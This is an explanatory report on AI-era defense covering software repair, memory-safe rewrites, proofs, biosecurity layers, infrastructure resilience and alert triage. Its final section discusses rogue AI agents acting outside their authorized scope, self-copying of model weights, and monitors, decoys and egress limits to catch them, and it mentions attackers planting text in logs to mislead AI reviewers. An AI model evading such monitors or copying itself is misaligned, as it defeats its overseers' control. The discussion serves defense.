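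In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which people can download and run without the developer's permission. AISI and its American counterpart tested it on a simulated 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

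The gap was wider on the harder skill of turning software flaws into working attacks. In tests on 41 recent flaws in a browser component, the best closed models used about 20 to gain complete control over what the program ran, and Kimi K3 did so with none. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, was therefore much closer to the leading models at moving through a weakly defended network than at building difficult new attacks. That puts organizations with old software and default passwords at risk, because attackers can break into them without a new attack. The closed models ran without their usual safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from them, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking.

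Kimi K3 was announced about 100 days after Glasswing launched, slightly more than one 90-day disclosure period. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into AISI's hardened network on every attempt. Defenders who repair flaws one at a time, at the pace shown in the table above, are unlikely to keep up with attackers who have such models.

### Rewriting software in safer languages

The alternative is to change software so that a whole class of flaws can't occur. This also deals with a problem in the flaw-pool calculation, which is that every update adds new flaws for the attacker to find.

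Such a change would remove flaws like the October one in Linux. The kernel released a piece of memory while another processor might still be reading it, and an attacker who refilled that memory in time could influence what the kernel did next. In C, the language of most of the kernel, programmers must avoid this mistake themselves. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, ordinary code that could make this mistake will not compile into a runnable program. About two-thirds of the 95 flaws that Anthropic's dashboard listed from the public CVE catalog in November are memory errors. The share would be lower in software that relies less on C.

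The remaining third includes flaws that this remedy would not fix. One of them, in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, would have let an attacker forge the certificate proving that a website belongs to a bank. It is a logic error, so a faithful translation into Rust would preserve it.

Rewriting software used to be too expensive for most projects. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, described using AI to port 535,496 lines of Bun's code in 11 days. No team could write or review that much code by hand in that time. One reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need more than 33 forty-hour weeks. A port this fast therefore depends on its tests, and Zhang and colleagues' rejected patches show how an AI can change a program's behavior in ways the tests don't check. It is safer to start with the parts that read untrusted data, such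 as image decoders, and to run the old and new versions side by side on the same inputs.

Not all old code needs rewriting. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in memory-safe languages. They kept most of the old code, and bug fixes gradually made it safer.

It takes less work to keep the old code and add checks that stop the program when it tries to write outside its memory. CodeMender added such checks to part of libwebp, an image library whose flaws attackers had used to break into iPhones. An attacker may still be able to crash the program, but that is much better than letting the attacker take control of it.

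### What a proof guarantees

Formal verification, which uses machine-checked proofs, can rule out any error that someone can describe precisely in a program's specification. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs someone tries, a proof covers every possible input.

The obstacle to formal verification has been labor. In the best-known example, the proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, took roughly 20 person-years. AI suits this work unusually well because the proof checker rejects bad proofs, which largely removes the human review bottleneck that slows down patches. People have to review the specification instead, which is usually much shorter than the program or the proof.

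But a proof can mislead if the specification is incomplete. If a specification requires only that a sorting program return a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof is valid. In a subtler real case, researchers had proved important properties of the exchange that sets up an encrypted Wi-Fi connection, yet in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke it by tricking devices into reinstalling a key they were already using. The proofs were correct, but they hadn't covered when a device installs its key.

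A proof also covers only the part of the system that it describes. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. When researchers at the University of Utah tested several compilers on random programs, they found errors in CompCert too, but only in the parts outside the proof. A proof about software also assumes that the hardware behaves as specified, and the Spectre attacks of 2018 showed that processors can leak secrets while running correct programs.

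This makes proofs most useful to a program director for small components that a lot depends on, such as encryption libraries and the code that decides who may open a file. The director should not let the AI that writes the proof control the specification, and should also have someone try to think of a bad program that satisfies the specification.

### Isolation for what nobody will rewrite

Most old software will not be rewritten or proved correct, but isolation limits what an attacker gains by breaking into it. A browser, for instance, runs each website's code in a compartment with few privileges, and a hospital can place an old scanner on a network where it can reach only the records server.

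The barrier is also software with flaws. Each of the 948 attacks on Linux gave a restricted account full control, so a barrier that consists only of Linux accounts is weaker than it seemed. Anthropic's dashboard also lists a flaw in Firecracker, a tool that keeps different customers' programs apart on shared computers. Amazon wrote Firecracker in Rust, but the flaw was still a memory error. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks in marked blocks of code, and software this close to the hardware sometimes needs that.

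So the barrier should be small enough to examine thoroughly, and ideally to prove correct. DARPA tried this during the 2010s with an autonomous helicopter. Engineers put seL4 underneath its software and gave professional attackers control of one compartment, which ran ordinary Linux. The attackers couldn't get from there to the flight controls. But they were people with limited time, so anyone who wants to rely on such a barrier now should repeat the test with the strongest AI models available.

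## Biological defense: slowing, detecting and stopping an outbreak

Biological defenses take longer to deploy than a software repair, which a company can send to a million machines overnight. Somebody has to make the lamps, masks and vaccine doses, deliver them and persuade people to use them. AI speeds up some of that work a great deal and some of it hardly at all, so a program director has to know which step takes longest for each kind of protection.

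In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt divided biological defense into three parts. He expected that thousands of skilled people would soon be able to start a pandemic deliberately. Delay means keeping the necessary knowledge and materials from them while governments build the other two parts. Detect means noticing any spreading pathogen early, even one that nobody has seen before. Defend means preventing infections, mainly with physical measures such as cleaner air and better masks. Esvelt has a stake in the plan because he co-founded SecureBio, which works on detection, and the SecureDNA Foundation, which works on DNA screening.

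### What delay has to hold back

Esvelt wanted to limit dangerous knowledge by having governments stop funding research that identifies viruses able to cause pandemics, including much dual-use pathogen prediction. He also proposed a test-ban treaty and insurance against catastrophic accidents. AI complicates the effort to limit knowledge because people might use language models to learn laboratory skills that they would otherwise learn slowly from a supervisor.

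The best measurement of that danger comes from a trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together represented making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

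Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). So few people succeeded that the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be or multiplying it by 2.6. In a later analysis that they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

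The trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find, but an attacker might take longer than eight weeks or work with others. The models often gave wrong answers on the more specialized steps, where newer models may make fewer errors. The estimate of 1.4 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for today's systems.

Developers' claims about later models go beyond the measurements they have published. OpenAI has applied its strictest biology safeguards since July 2025, when it first treated a model, ChatGPT agent, as having "High" capability in biology. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests show advanced models can meaningfully assist biology work, and that the company expects this ability to spread. The paper gives no figure to compare with the trial's results and doesn't separate help for novices from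 help for experts. If AI makes laboratory skill more common, control over physical materials becomes more important.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA by sending a company the sequence they want as text, and some now make it themselves on a benchtop machine. Screening adds two checks before anyone makes the DNA. Gammack, who writes from inside the industry, describes them in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The company first compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. These checks cost money and delay customers, so a company that skips them may win the business. Gammack therefore wants Congress to make screening compulsory.

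On November 5, 2026, the United States made some screening of synthetic DNA purchases compulsory. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop DNA synthesizers from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. They don't bind privately funded buyers, other countries, or the owners of machines already in use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has to make the system work, wasn't given enough money for the job. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thought it necessary but only one tool among many, and wanted more spent on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

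NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close the domestic gap in screening with legislative text that already exists. The foreign gap may narrow without a treaty, since companies abroad may adopt American screening rules to keep access to American customers, as Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

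AI affects DNA screening in two ways. It helps scientists design useful sequences that resemble nothing in nature, which are harder to catch for a system that looks for resemblance to known threats. It may also help screeners judge what a sequence would do. An American standard was due to switch from resemblance to function on October 13, but eleven days earlier, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) pointed out that the promised guidance had not appeared. Two screening organizations, Fourth Eon and SecureDNA, are using OpenAI's biology model to judge function, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. Wrongly approved orders can go unnoticed, so a screening system's operator needs to test it regularly with realistic orders, whether or not it uses AI.

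The length of the delay depends mostly on how many companies screen. Esvelt estimated that secure and universal screening could cut unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the funder Sentinel Bio's less demanding goals for 2030, which are for over 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 percent of providers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If all companies were the same size, 80 percent screened, and 90 percent of those recognized a given dangerous order, then 72 percent of companies would refuse it and 28 percent would fill it. That would cut access less than fourfold, while a hundredfold cut would require 99 percent of companies to refuse. Better AI can raise the share of screening companies that recognize a dangerous order, but only laws and inspections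 can do much to raise the share of companies that screen.

### Detecting an outbreak from sewage and swabs

Most disease tests look for a known pathogen. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, and software then searches for fragments whose share keeps growing exponentially at one site, or that turn up at several. This doesn't require knowing the pathogen in advance, so it can catch a virus that no doctor has described, including one that spreads silently for years, as HIV did. Tests for a known pathogen are far more sensitive, and Esvelt would use them to map how far a pathogen has spread as soon as there is a specific one to look for.

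He suggested sampling wastewater at major airports, and perhaps air filters and flight crews. In 2022 he estimated that covering all 328 American ports of entry would cost under a billion dollars a year, and that a basic global network could cost as little as tens of millions. Unlike sewage, patient samples connect a genetic sequence to an illness and to a person whom doctors can treat, but they arrive only after somebody has become sick enough to seek care.

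Early detection is valuable because outbreaks can grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, 100 infections become 12,800 in three weeks. At that rate, detecting an outbreak three weeks sooner leaves health workers with 1/128 as many people to find, and even nine days cuts the number to one-eighth.

The same arithmetic helps choose between improvements. If a site can detect a virus once one traveler in 1,000 carries it, ten times as much sequencing might detect it at one in 10,000. That would gain about ten days but multiply the largest item in the budget. If results take ten days to reach an official after a sewage sample is collected, cutting the delay to three days would gain a week and may cost much less.

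AI can do much of the analysis needed to detect an outbreak. Exame's *OpenAI anuncia programa de biodefesa para organizações que utilizam sua IA* (2026) reports that SecureBio's detection team is using OpenAI's model in a system meant to find new outbreaks faster from wastewater and nasal swabs. However, AI can't collect the samples or make a government share an embarrassing result. It can also raise false alarms more quickly, and an official who has closed an airport over a false alarm will hesitate the next time. A program should therefore publish how often its alarms are wrong, as well as how early they come.

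### Cleaner indoor air

Cleaning indoor air with ventilation or filters works against airborne diseases even when no one has noticed an outbreak, and people in the room don't have to do anything. Airliners exchange their cabin air more than 20 times an hour, and passengers had a much lower risk of catching Covid on board than in other indoor spaces. Esvelt reports that bringing ordinary buildings up to that level is expensive and often noisy.

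His preferred addition was far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 200 to 230 nanometers. It damages viruses and bacteria, but proteins absorb it so strongly that it doesn't get through the outermost layer of the skin or eye. A dose of one or two millijoules per square centimeter removes about 90 percent of the pathogens in air or on a surface.

The speed of disinfection depends on how much light the safety limits allow. An American standards body accepted 478 millijoules per square centimeter of skin a day, while an international one allowed only 23. Spread evenly over eight hours, the higher limit delivers enough light to inactivate 90 percent of a pathogen within one or two minutes, and the lower one takes about 20 to 40. Someone talking across a table can infect a listener in seconds, so lamps at either limit would do little to prevent infection during close conversation. Esvelt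 suggested fixtures that brighten only while people speak, though lamps at the time couldn't do this.

When he wrote, researchers had shown that the light kills germs but had not tested whether it stops people from infecting one another. He proposed installing lamps at many of an employer's sites, switching on a random half and testing the staff for a year. Safety studies take just as long. In one he cites, mice prone to skin cancer received the light five days a week for 66 weeks without visible harm. AI can help plan such a study and analyze the results, but it can't shorten the exposure period, so there is good reason to start these studies before anyone needs the results.

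Cost is the part AI might change most. Esvelt estimated that lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for 100 square meters, and that common infections cost the United States about $2,000 a year per worker. If ten people share that space, infections cost their employer around $20,000 a year, so the lamps would have to prevent at least half of these infections to pay for themselves. Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) could be much cheaper, but their efficiency had to rise at least fiftyfold first. An AI system that speeds up research on better LEDs could therefore do more for clean air than one that designs layouts for lamps few employers will buy. Electricians would still have to install the new lamps one building at a time.

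### Protective equipment

Masks and respirators protect the wearer even when every effort to slow the outbreak has failed. Esvelt mainly wanted to protect the people who keep food, water, power, policing and hospitals running, about a tenth of the American population by his count. If they stay home out of fear, a pandemic can lead to societal collapse.

He wanted a better powered respirator, a device in which a battery-driven pump pushes filtered air into a mask. It would have to be comfortable enough to wear all day, leave most of the face visible, and still work if the wearer lifts it for a moment. He used measles to illustrate the difficulty. Someone in a small room with a patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units, and a good filter would reduce that to between one and six, which might still be enough to infect them. He stressed that such estimates are very imprecise,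 and thought that adding germicidal LEDs inside the respirator would solve the problem.

AI could help engineers compare seals, airflow and face shapes, but the equipment has to be stockpiled before an outbreak. Factories that start production during one compete with every other country for the same parts. Esvelt estimated that equipping essential workers, counted as a seventh of the population, would cost less than $300 a person. Workers also have to believe that the equipment works, which is much easier if they have already worn it in a drill.

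### Adding the layers together

The reproduction number is the average number of people that each infected person infects. Above one, an outbreak grows, and below one it shrinks. Take a new airborne pathogen with a reproduction number of 5 and four layers of protection. Clean air cuts transmission by 40 percent, masks by 35 percent, and testing, with infected people staying home, by 30 percent. A partly effective vaccine or treatment cuts it by another 30 percent. These figures are invented. If the layers act independently, the remaining shares multiply:

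5 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 0.96

Together, these four measures are just enough, though each stops less than half of transmission. The next table shows what happens if one of them fails. It assumes 100 new infections in the first week and one week between each infection and those it causes. With a reproduction number of 5, cases would then double about every three days.

| Layers working | Reproduction number | New infections per week, ten weeks later |
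|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.96 | 63 |
| All except the vaccine or treatment | 1.37 | 2,200 |
| All except masks | 1.47 | 4,700 |
| All except clean air | 1.59 | 10,500 |
| None | 5 | Nearly a billion, if immunity didn't slow it |

The combination has no safety margin, because losing any one layer turns a shrinking outbreak into a growing one. Adding a fifth layer that cut transmission by 40 percent would keep the reproduction number at or below 0.96 if any one layer failed. Three working layers don't stop the outbreak, but they give people a lot of time, as the difference between 10,500 and a billion in the table shows.

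A layer can also fail because people use it less, even if the equipment still works. Suppose the 35 percent reduction in transmission from masks comes from masks that block 70 percent of transmission in the half of risky encounters where people wear them. If people lose faith in the advice and wear masks in only a quarter of those encounters, the reproduction number rises to 1.21, and better mask design can't easily make up the difference.

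The calculation also assumes that the layers are independent, but masks and clean air both rely on the infection spreading through the air. If a fifth of transmission happens by touch, where neither helps, the total rises to 1.25 even with all four layers working as designed. A director can look for this kind of common-cause failure by asking which layers would stop working together if one belief about the pathogen were wrong.

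A more contagious pathogen could overwhelm the same defense. In a population without immunity, each measles case infects perhaps 15 other people, and these four layers would reduce that only to about three.

### Vaccines, treatments and the Ebola outbreak of 2026

Vaccines get most of the money in pandemic plans. One American preparedness plan requested over two-thirds of its funding for biomedicine. Esvelt saw a problem with timing. Scientists can design a genetic vaccine within a day of reading a virus's genome, but testing, approval, manufacturing and distribution take months. Official plans aim to have a vaccine 100 days after sequencing. By that point, Omicron, a variant of the Covid virus, had infected a quarter of the US population.

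If design takes one day out of 100, an AI that designs vaccines instantly shortens the wait by one percent. Layers of physical protection help far more. With no protection, the imaginary pathogen above doubles 33 times in 100 days, which is enough to run out of people to infect. With the first three layers in place, weekly cases grow about 85-fold in the same period, so a vaccine that arrives on day 100 can still end the outbreak.

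An Ebola outbreak in 2026 has tested how fast vaccines arrive. The Bundibugyo strain had no licensed vaccine when the World Health Organization declared an emergency over it on May 17 (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*). Researchers in several countries moved quickly, and the first human trials began within weeks. But the outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo grew past 7,200 confirmed cases by September 13, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026), and past 12,100 by November 30, with nearly 6,000 deaths.

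The first vaccine designed for this strain, from Oxford and the Serum Institute of India, entered an efficacy trial, which tests whether it prevents disease, at about the start of December. This was roughly 200 days after the declaration, twice the official target, and the trial has not yet produced a result. The Serum Institute had already made about 620,000 doses, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa*, and the vaccine reuses the technology of the Oxford Covid vaccine, so neither manufacturing nor design held it up. The remaining work included safety trials in Britain and Uganda, a review by independent advisers, approval by Congolese regulators, and finding and enrolling the contacts of confirmed patients. AI can help prepare the documents for these steps. It can also forecast where cases will appear so that trial teams are in the right place, and CEPI, a coalition that funds epidemic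 vaccines, is paying for modeling to do this. But an efficacy trial can't finish until enough people have been exposed.

No vaccine was ready because outbreaks of this kind are so rare that developers "do not have a reliable market", as a CEPI official told Swissinfo (*Ebola vaccine*). CEPI has since committed more than $60 million to several candidates, and Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries, has approved up to $40 million for production. In late October, IAVI (2026) announced American funding for another candidate, which still needed a manufacturing process and a first human trial.

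This suggests instead using AI to prepare vaccines before an outbreak. If design costs little, a program can develop candidates for many virus families now and pay for early human trials of each, leaving only the efficacy trial and final production for when an outbreak begins. The same approach suits antiviral drugs that work against whole families of viruses, though Esvelt warned against relying on any medicine alone. The right layers of defense also depend on the disease. Ebola spreads through bodily fluids, so filters and lamps would have done little in Congo, where health workers needed gowns, gloves and people willing to name their contacts.

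### OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI started the first large biodefense program to describe its aim as "defensive acceleration." On May 29, 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced free access to GPT-Rosalind, its biology model, for vetted developers of defensive tools. Selected American and allied government teams could also apply to use it. This is a form of trusted access, which the company can narrow or withdraw.

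The first partners cover all three of Esvelt's parts. Fourth Eon and SecureDNA work on screening, SecureBio on detection, and CEPI on faster vaccines, including one for the Ebola outbreak. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is combining the model with simulations and laboratory tests to find better drug and vaccine candidates. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen altered enzymes, both for treatments and for characterizing biological threats. The five questions about dual-use work are most needed for characterizing threats.

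The action plan that followed in June excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or contagious. It also adds clean air and respiratory protection to the list of things AI might speed up. OpenAI acknowledges that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing, clinics and trust.

The announcement and the plan describe partners and intentions but report no measured gain in speed or protection. In October, OpenAI widened sponsored access to eligible university groups (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*), and their work may eventually produce evidence. The Ebola vaccine was a natural place to show a benefit, but the announcement of its efficacy trial credits years of earlier research and long partnerships and does not mention AI.

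The June plan includes a commitment to measure impact and to separate promising demonstrations from validated progress. Each partner already has a measure it could use. Fourth Eon could publish the share of realistic test orders that its screening catches with and without the model, and how many legitimate customers the screening delays. SecureBio could report the days from sample to alarm and the rate of false alarms, and CEPI could report the days saved at each stage between a genome and a first dose. The partners would need to record how long these steps took before they adopted the model, because otherwise nobody could tell how much of an improvement came from AI.

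## Protecting infrastructure and detecting attacks

Some attacks will succeed even if defenders repair software quickly and stockpile vaccines. The harm they do then depends on how long essential services stay down and how soon somebody notices the attacker. In late July 2026, attackers hit the control systems of more than 30 community water utilities in Minnesota. According to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026), the plant in Braham went offline, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed. Plymouth had trouble communicating with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations but kept operating by hand. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* (2026) reports that attackers also hit nine water systems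 in Michigan. Officials in both states said the water stayed safe.

### Running without the computers

Most of these utilities kept going because their staff could still operate the equipment manually, which can give a utility a lot of time to restore its systems. After a ransomware attack in March 2026, workers in Minot, North Dakota, read gauges by hand for 16 hours, and the city needed more than two weeks to set up a new server. The water supply to about 80,000 people was unaffected, according to National Law Review's *Water Treatment Facility Downed with Ransomware Attack* (2026). Manual operation costs little while people know how to do it, but a utility that lets AI run its pumps with fewer staff could lose the skill within a few years. Anyone automating a plant should also pay for people to practice running it by hand.

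Isolation means cutting the equipment that runs a service off from the internet, the office network and outside suppliers. In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate sets operators the goal of running vital systems in isolation for three months and being able to rebuild them rapidly. The American cybersecurity agency CISA launched an initiative of the same name in May 2026. It isn't binding, but operators are expected to assume that telephones, internet and vendors may be unreliable and that attackers may already be inside, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). A plant that isolated itself would lose access to any AI defender running in a distant data center. An AI defender therefore has to run on site or finish its work before the crisis.

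An operator also has to know about a connection before it can cut it. On December 29, 2025, an attacker shut down the steam turbine at a Polish plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) traces the intrusion to a private mobile network that linked the plant to the regional grid company. The turbine stopped at about 7:00, and by about 7:30 staff had begun resetting the controllers and reloading saved copies of their programs. No customer lost heat or electricity, although the attacker remained in the network until about 10:10. Resetting the controllers also erased their logs, and the investigation took more than three months. Keeping copies of the logs on another machine would help staff recover quickly without losing evidence.

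Redundancy can make even a successful attack almost harmless. The same attacker damaged equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms, which lost contact with the grid companies but kept generating. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) concludes that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all the farms had stopped. In July 2026 an attack reportedly took a small British generator offline for four days, with no noticeable effect on national supply, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026).

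The table gives an example of each measure for five essential services.

| Service | Isolation | Redundancy | Manual fallback | Spares and reserves | Drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Separate plant controls from office networks | Several stations that can start without outside power | Crews operate switches at substations | Transformers, controllers, fuel | Restart a region without public telephones |
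| Water | Cut remote access to pumps | Extra wells and storage towers | Staff read gauges and run pumps | Controllers, treatment chemicals | Spend a day without control computers |
| Communications | Give grid operators their own network | Radio and satellite links | Printed contact lists | Batteries, generators, antennas | Run for 24 hours on backup power |
| Finance | Keep an offline copy of accounts | A separate route for payments | Cash and paper records | Backup servers, banknotes | Rebuild accounts from the offline copy |
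| Food | Separate warehouse controls from ordering | More than one distributor | Orders by telephone | Stored food, fuel for trucks | Supply stores for a week without electronic orders |

A cyberattack can cause food shortages without affecting the food itself. In June 2025 United Natural Foods, the main distributor for the American grocery chain Whole Foods, shut down its ordering systems after a cyberattack, and some stores had empty shelves. The company later estimated that it lost $350 million to $400 million in sales.

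Redundant systems in finance can all fail at once if they share a flaw. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at banks and airlines, and staff had to repair many of them one by one. AI could create the same weakness. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model a large group of agents that all run on the same AI model, and find that adding more agents doesn't reduce the risk that they all fail together. They also argue that no amount of monitoring can substitute for prevention when an action is irreversible. That result depends heavily on their assumption that no review can catch such an action in time, and their numbers are only illustrative. But the point about shared models is hard to dispute, so a director who buys AI defenders for several banks should avoid running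 them all on the same model.

### How Spain and Portugal got their power back

On April 28, 2025, the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds. Nobody attacked them, but restarting a country's grid takes much the same work whatever stopped it. The times below come from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025), Power Peak Digest, and the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

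| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 to 12:33:18 | Plants producing another 1,655 megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |
| 12:43 | Power from France reaches the first Spanish substation |
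| 15:30 | Eight separate islands of restored grid are running in Spain |
| 18:36 | Portugal reconnects to Spain |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| 04:00 | Every substation on Spain's transmission grid has power |
| 07:00 | 99.95 percent of Spanish demand is back |

Generators disconnect themselves when the voltage gets too high, to avoid damage. Those that disconnected in Spain had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it higher and caused more generators to disconnect. Equipment that could have lowered the voltage was available, but operators had to switch it on manually and didn't have time to do so. The automatic defense, which cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid, worked as designed. It couldn't stop the collapse because engineers had designed it mainly for a shortage of generation, not excess voltage.

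Power came in from France and Morocco while some stations inside Spain performed a black start, which means starting up without outside electricity. Each station that succeeded fed a small island of customers, and engineers then joined the islands together. Black-start attempts failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, which had to wait for power from their neighbors. Voice communications also failed at power stations and local grid companies. The expert panel recommended communications that last at least 24 hours in a blackout and don't depend on public networks, and realistic black-start tests at least every three years.

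Drills elsewhere had already exposed the communications problem. Participants in GridEx VI, a North American grid exercise held in November 2021, found that strained communications could "essentially halt the grid restoration process" (Homeland Security Today, *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks*). The 2025 exercise drew more than 370 organizations, 48 percent more than in 2023 (American Public Power Association, 2025). More participants will help only if someone then pays to fix the problems they find.

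### What AI can contribute, and what needs equipment

AI could have helped most in Spain before the blackout. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to control voltage could have prevented the cascade. An AI system could run thousands of such simulations, looking for combinations of small failures that nobody has thought to test. The panel also found that some generators disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and software could find such errors by checking the protection settings at every power station against the rules.

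The simulations would still have missed part of the problem, because grid operators had no data on what small rooftop solar systems were doing. Operators would also have to replace the manual switches, since a warning comes too late if a person needs several minutes to act on it.

After a grid collapse, AI can propose which lines to re-energize first and revise the plan when a power station fails to start, but it can't start the station. It can keep an inventory of spare parts and work out where to store them, but large transformers are mostly built to order, and buyers in the mid-2020s often waited two years or more for one. In the scenario of a 2023 exercise described by ASIS International (2024), explosives destroyed the spare equipment, and diesel shortages then threatened to delay repairs further. A program that spends its whole budget on planning software would still lack the parts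 it needs for repairs.

### Ten real attacks in a million events

Detectors miss some attacks and raise some false alarms, and adjusting a detector to reduce one of these errors usually increases the other. Suppose a company's network records one million events a day, and ten of them belong to real attacks. A detector that catches 99 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless events will produce about ten true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, reading a day's alerts takes 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The table compares this detector with two stricter ones, all three of them invented.

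| Attacks caught | Harmless events flagged | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 50% | 0.001% | 5 | 10 | 33% |

The last detector misses half the attacks, but an intruder usually has to take several steps, and a detector with an independent chance of catching each step will rarely miss them all. A company with two analysts may be safer with this detector than with one that produces more alerts than they can investigate.

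The weak point is the assumption that the chances of detection at each step are independent, since an intruder who looks like an ordinary employee at one step will probably look like one at the next. At another Polish plant, which supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, an intruder used standard Windows tools and worked mostly during business hours in the months before the December attack. The plant's security software detected a probable attempt to steal passwords, yet the intruder copied the whole database of user accounts in July. In December the same software blocked the program meant to destroy the plant's data. It is unclear from CERT Polska's account whether anyone acted on the earlier alert, and one alert could easily get lost among a thousand.

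AI can help by reading every alert. If a second check kept 95 percent of the true alerts and dismissed 98 percent of the false ones, analysts would get about nine true alerts and 20 false ones, which one person could read in a day. This works only if the second check uses evidence that the first one ignored, because otherwise both will flag the same harmless events. Attackers can also write text into the logs to mislead the AI.

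Another remedy is to make normal behavior more regular. A pump controller exchanges the same few messages with the same few machines every day, so a message from anywhere else is suspicious. CERT Polska recommends allowing only the connections that an industrial system needs and watching for departures from that pattern. This works much less well in an office, where people do new things all the time.

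The right interpretation of an alert also depends on what is happening elsewhere. Staff at the smaller Polish plant first blamed the shutdown on maintenance contractors, which was sensible because mistakes are much more common than sabotage. CERT Polska treated the shutdown as a possible attack because it knew about the other incidents that day. No single plant could have made that inference, so operators have good reason to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

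### Spotting rogue AI agents

A rogue AI agent, one that acts outside its authorized scope without a person directing it, is a new kind of intruder. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) calls it a blind spot in security doctrine, which plans for human enemies who can be deterred. The paper is about very capable systems, but defenders can practice on the milder version seen in the incidents of July 2026.

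The developer can detect attacks by its own agents far more easily than anyone else can, because it knows each agent's task and which systems the agent may touch. A connection to any other system is a clear warning, with few false alarms. A monitor that checked every connection against the list of permitted systems might have caught AISI's agents within minutes instead of three days.

The owner of an outside system sees much less. Many legitimate agents now browse websites and write code, so recognizing that a visitor is an AI doesn't show that it is rogue. If a hosting company handles a million agent sessions a day and ten are rogue, the detector in the first row of the table would again produce about 1,000 false alerts. Decoys, such as a fake password left where only an intruder would look for it, work better. If 30 percent of rogue agents and one in a million legitimate agents try the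 password, the company gets about three true alerts for each false one. The main weaknesses are that harmless agents may try the password out of curiosity and capable rogue agents may recognize the trap.

Developers could help outsiders detect attacks by attaching a signed identifier to their agents' traffic, so that a victim would know which developer to contact. An agent that had copied itself to another computer could leave the identifier off, so the better defense against self-copying is to make it slow. A model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can take up a terabyte. If the developer lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave its data center, copying a terabyte takes 100 days, which gives even a mediocre detector many chances to detect the copying.

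### Defending public information

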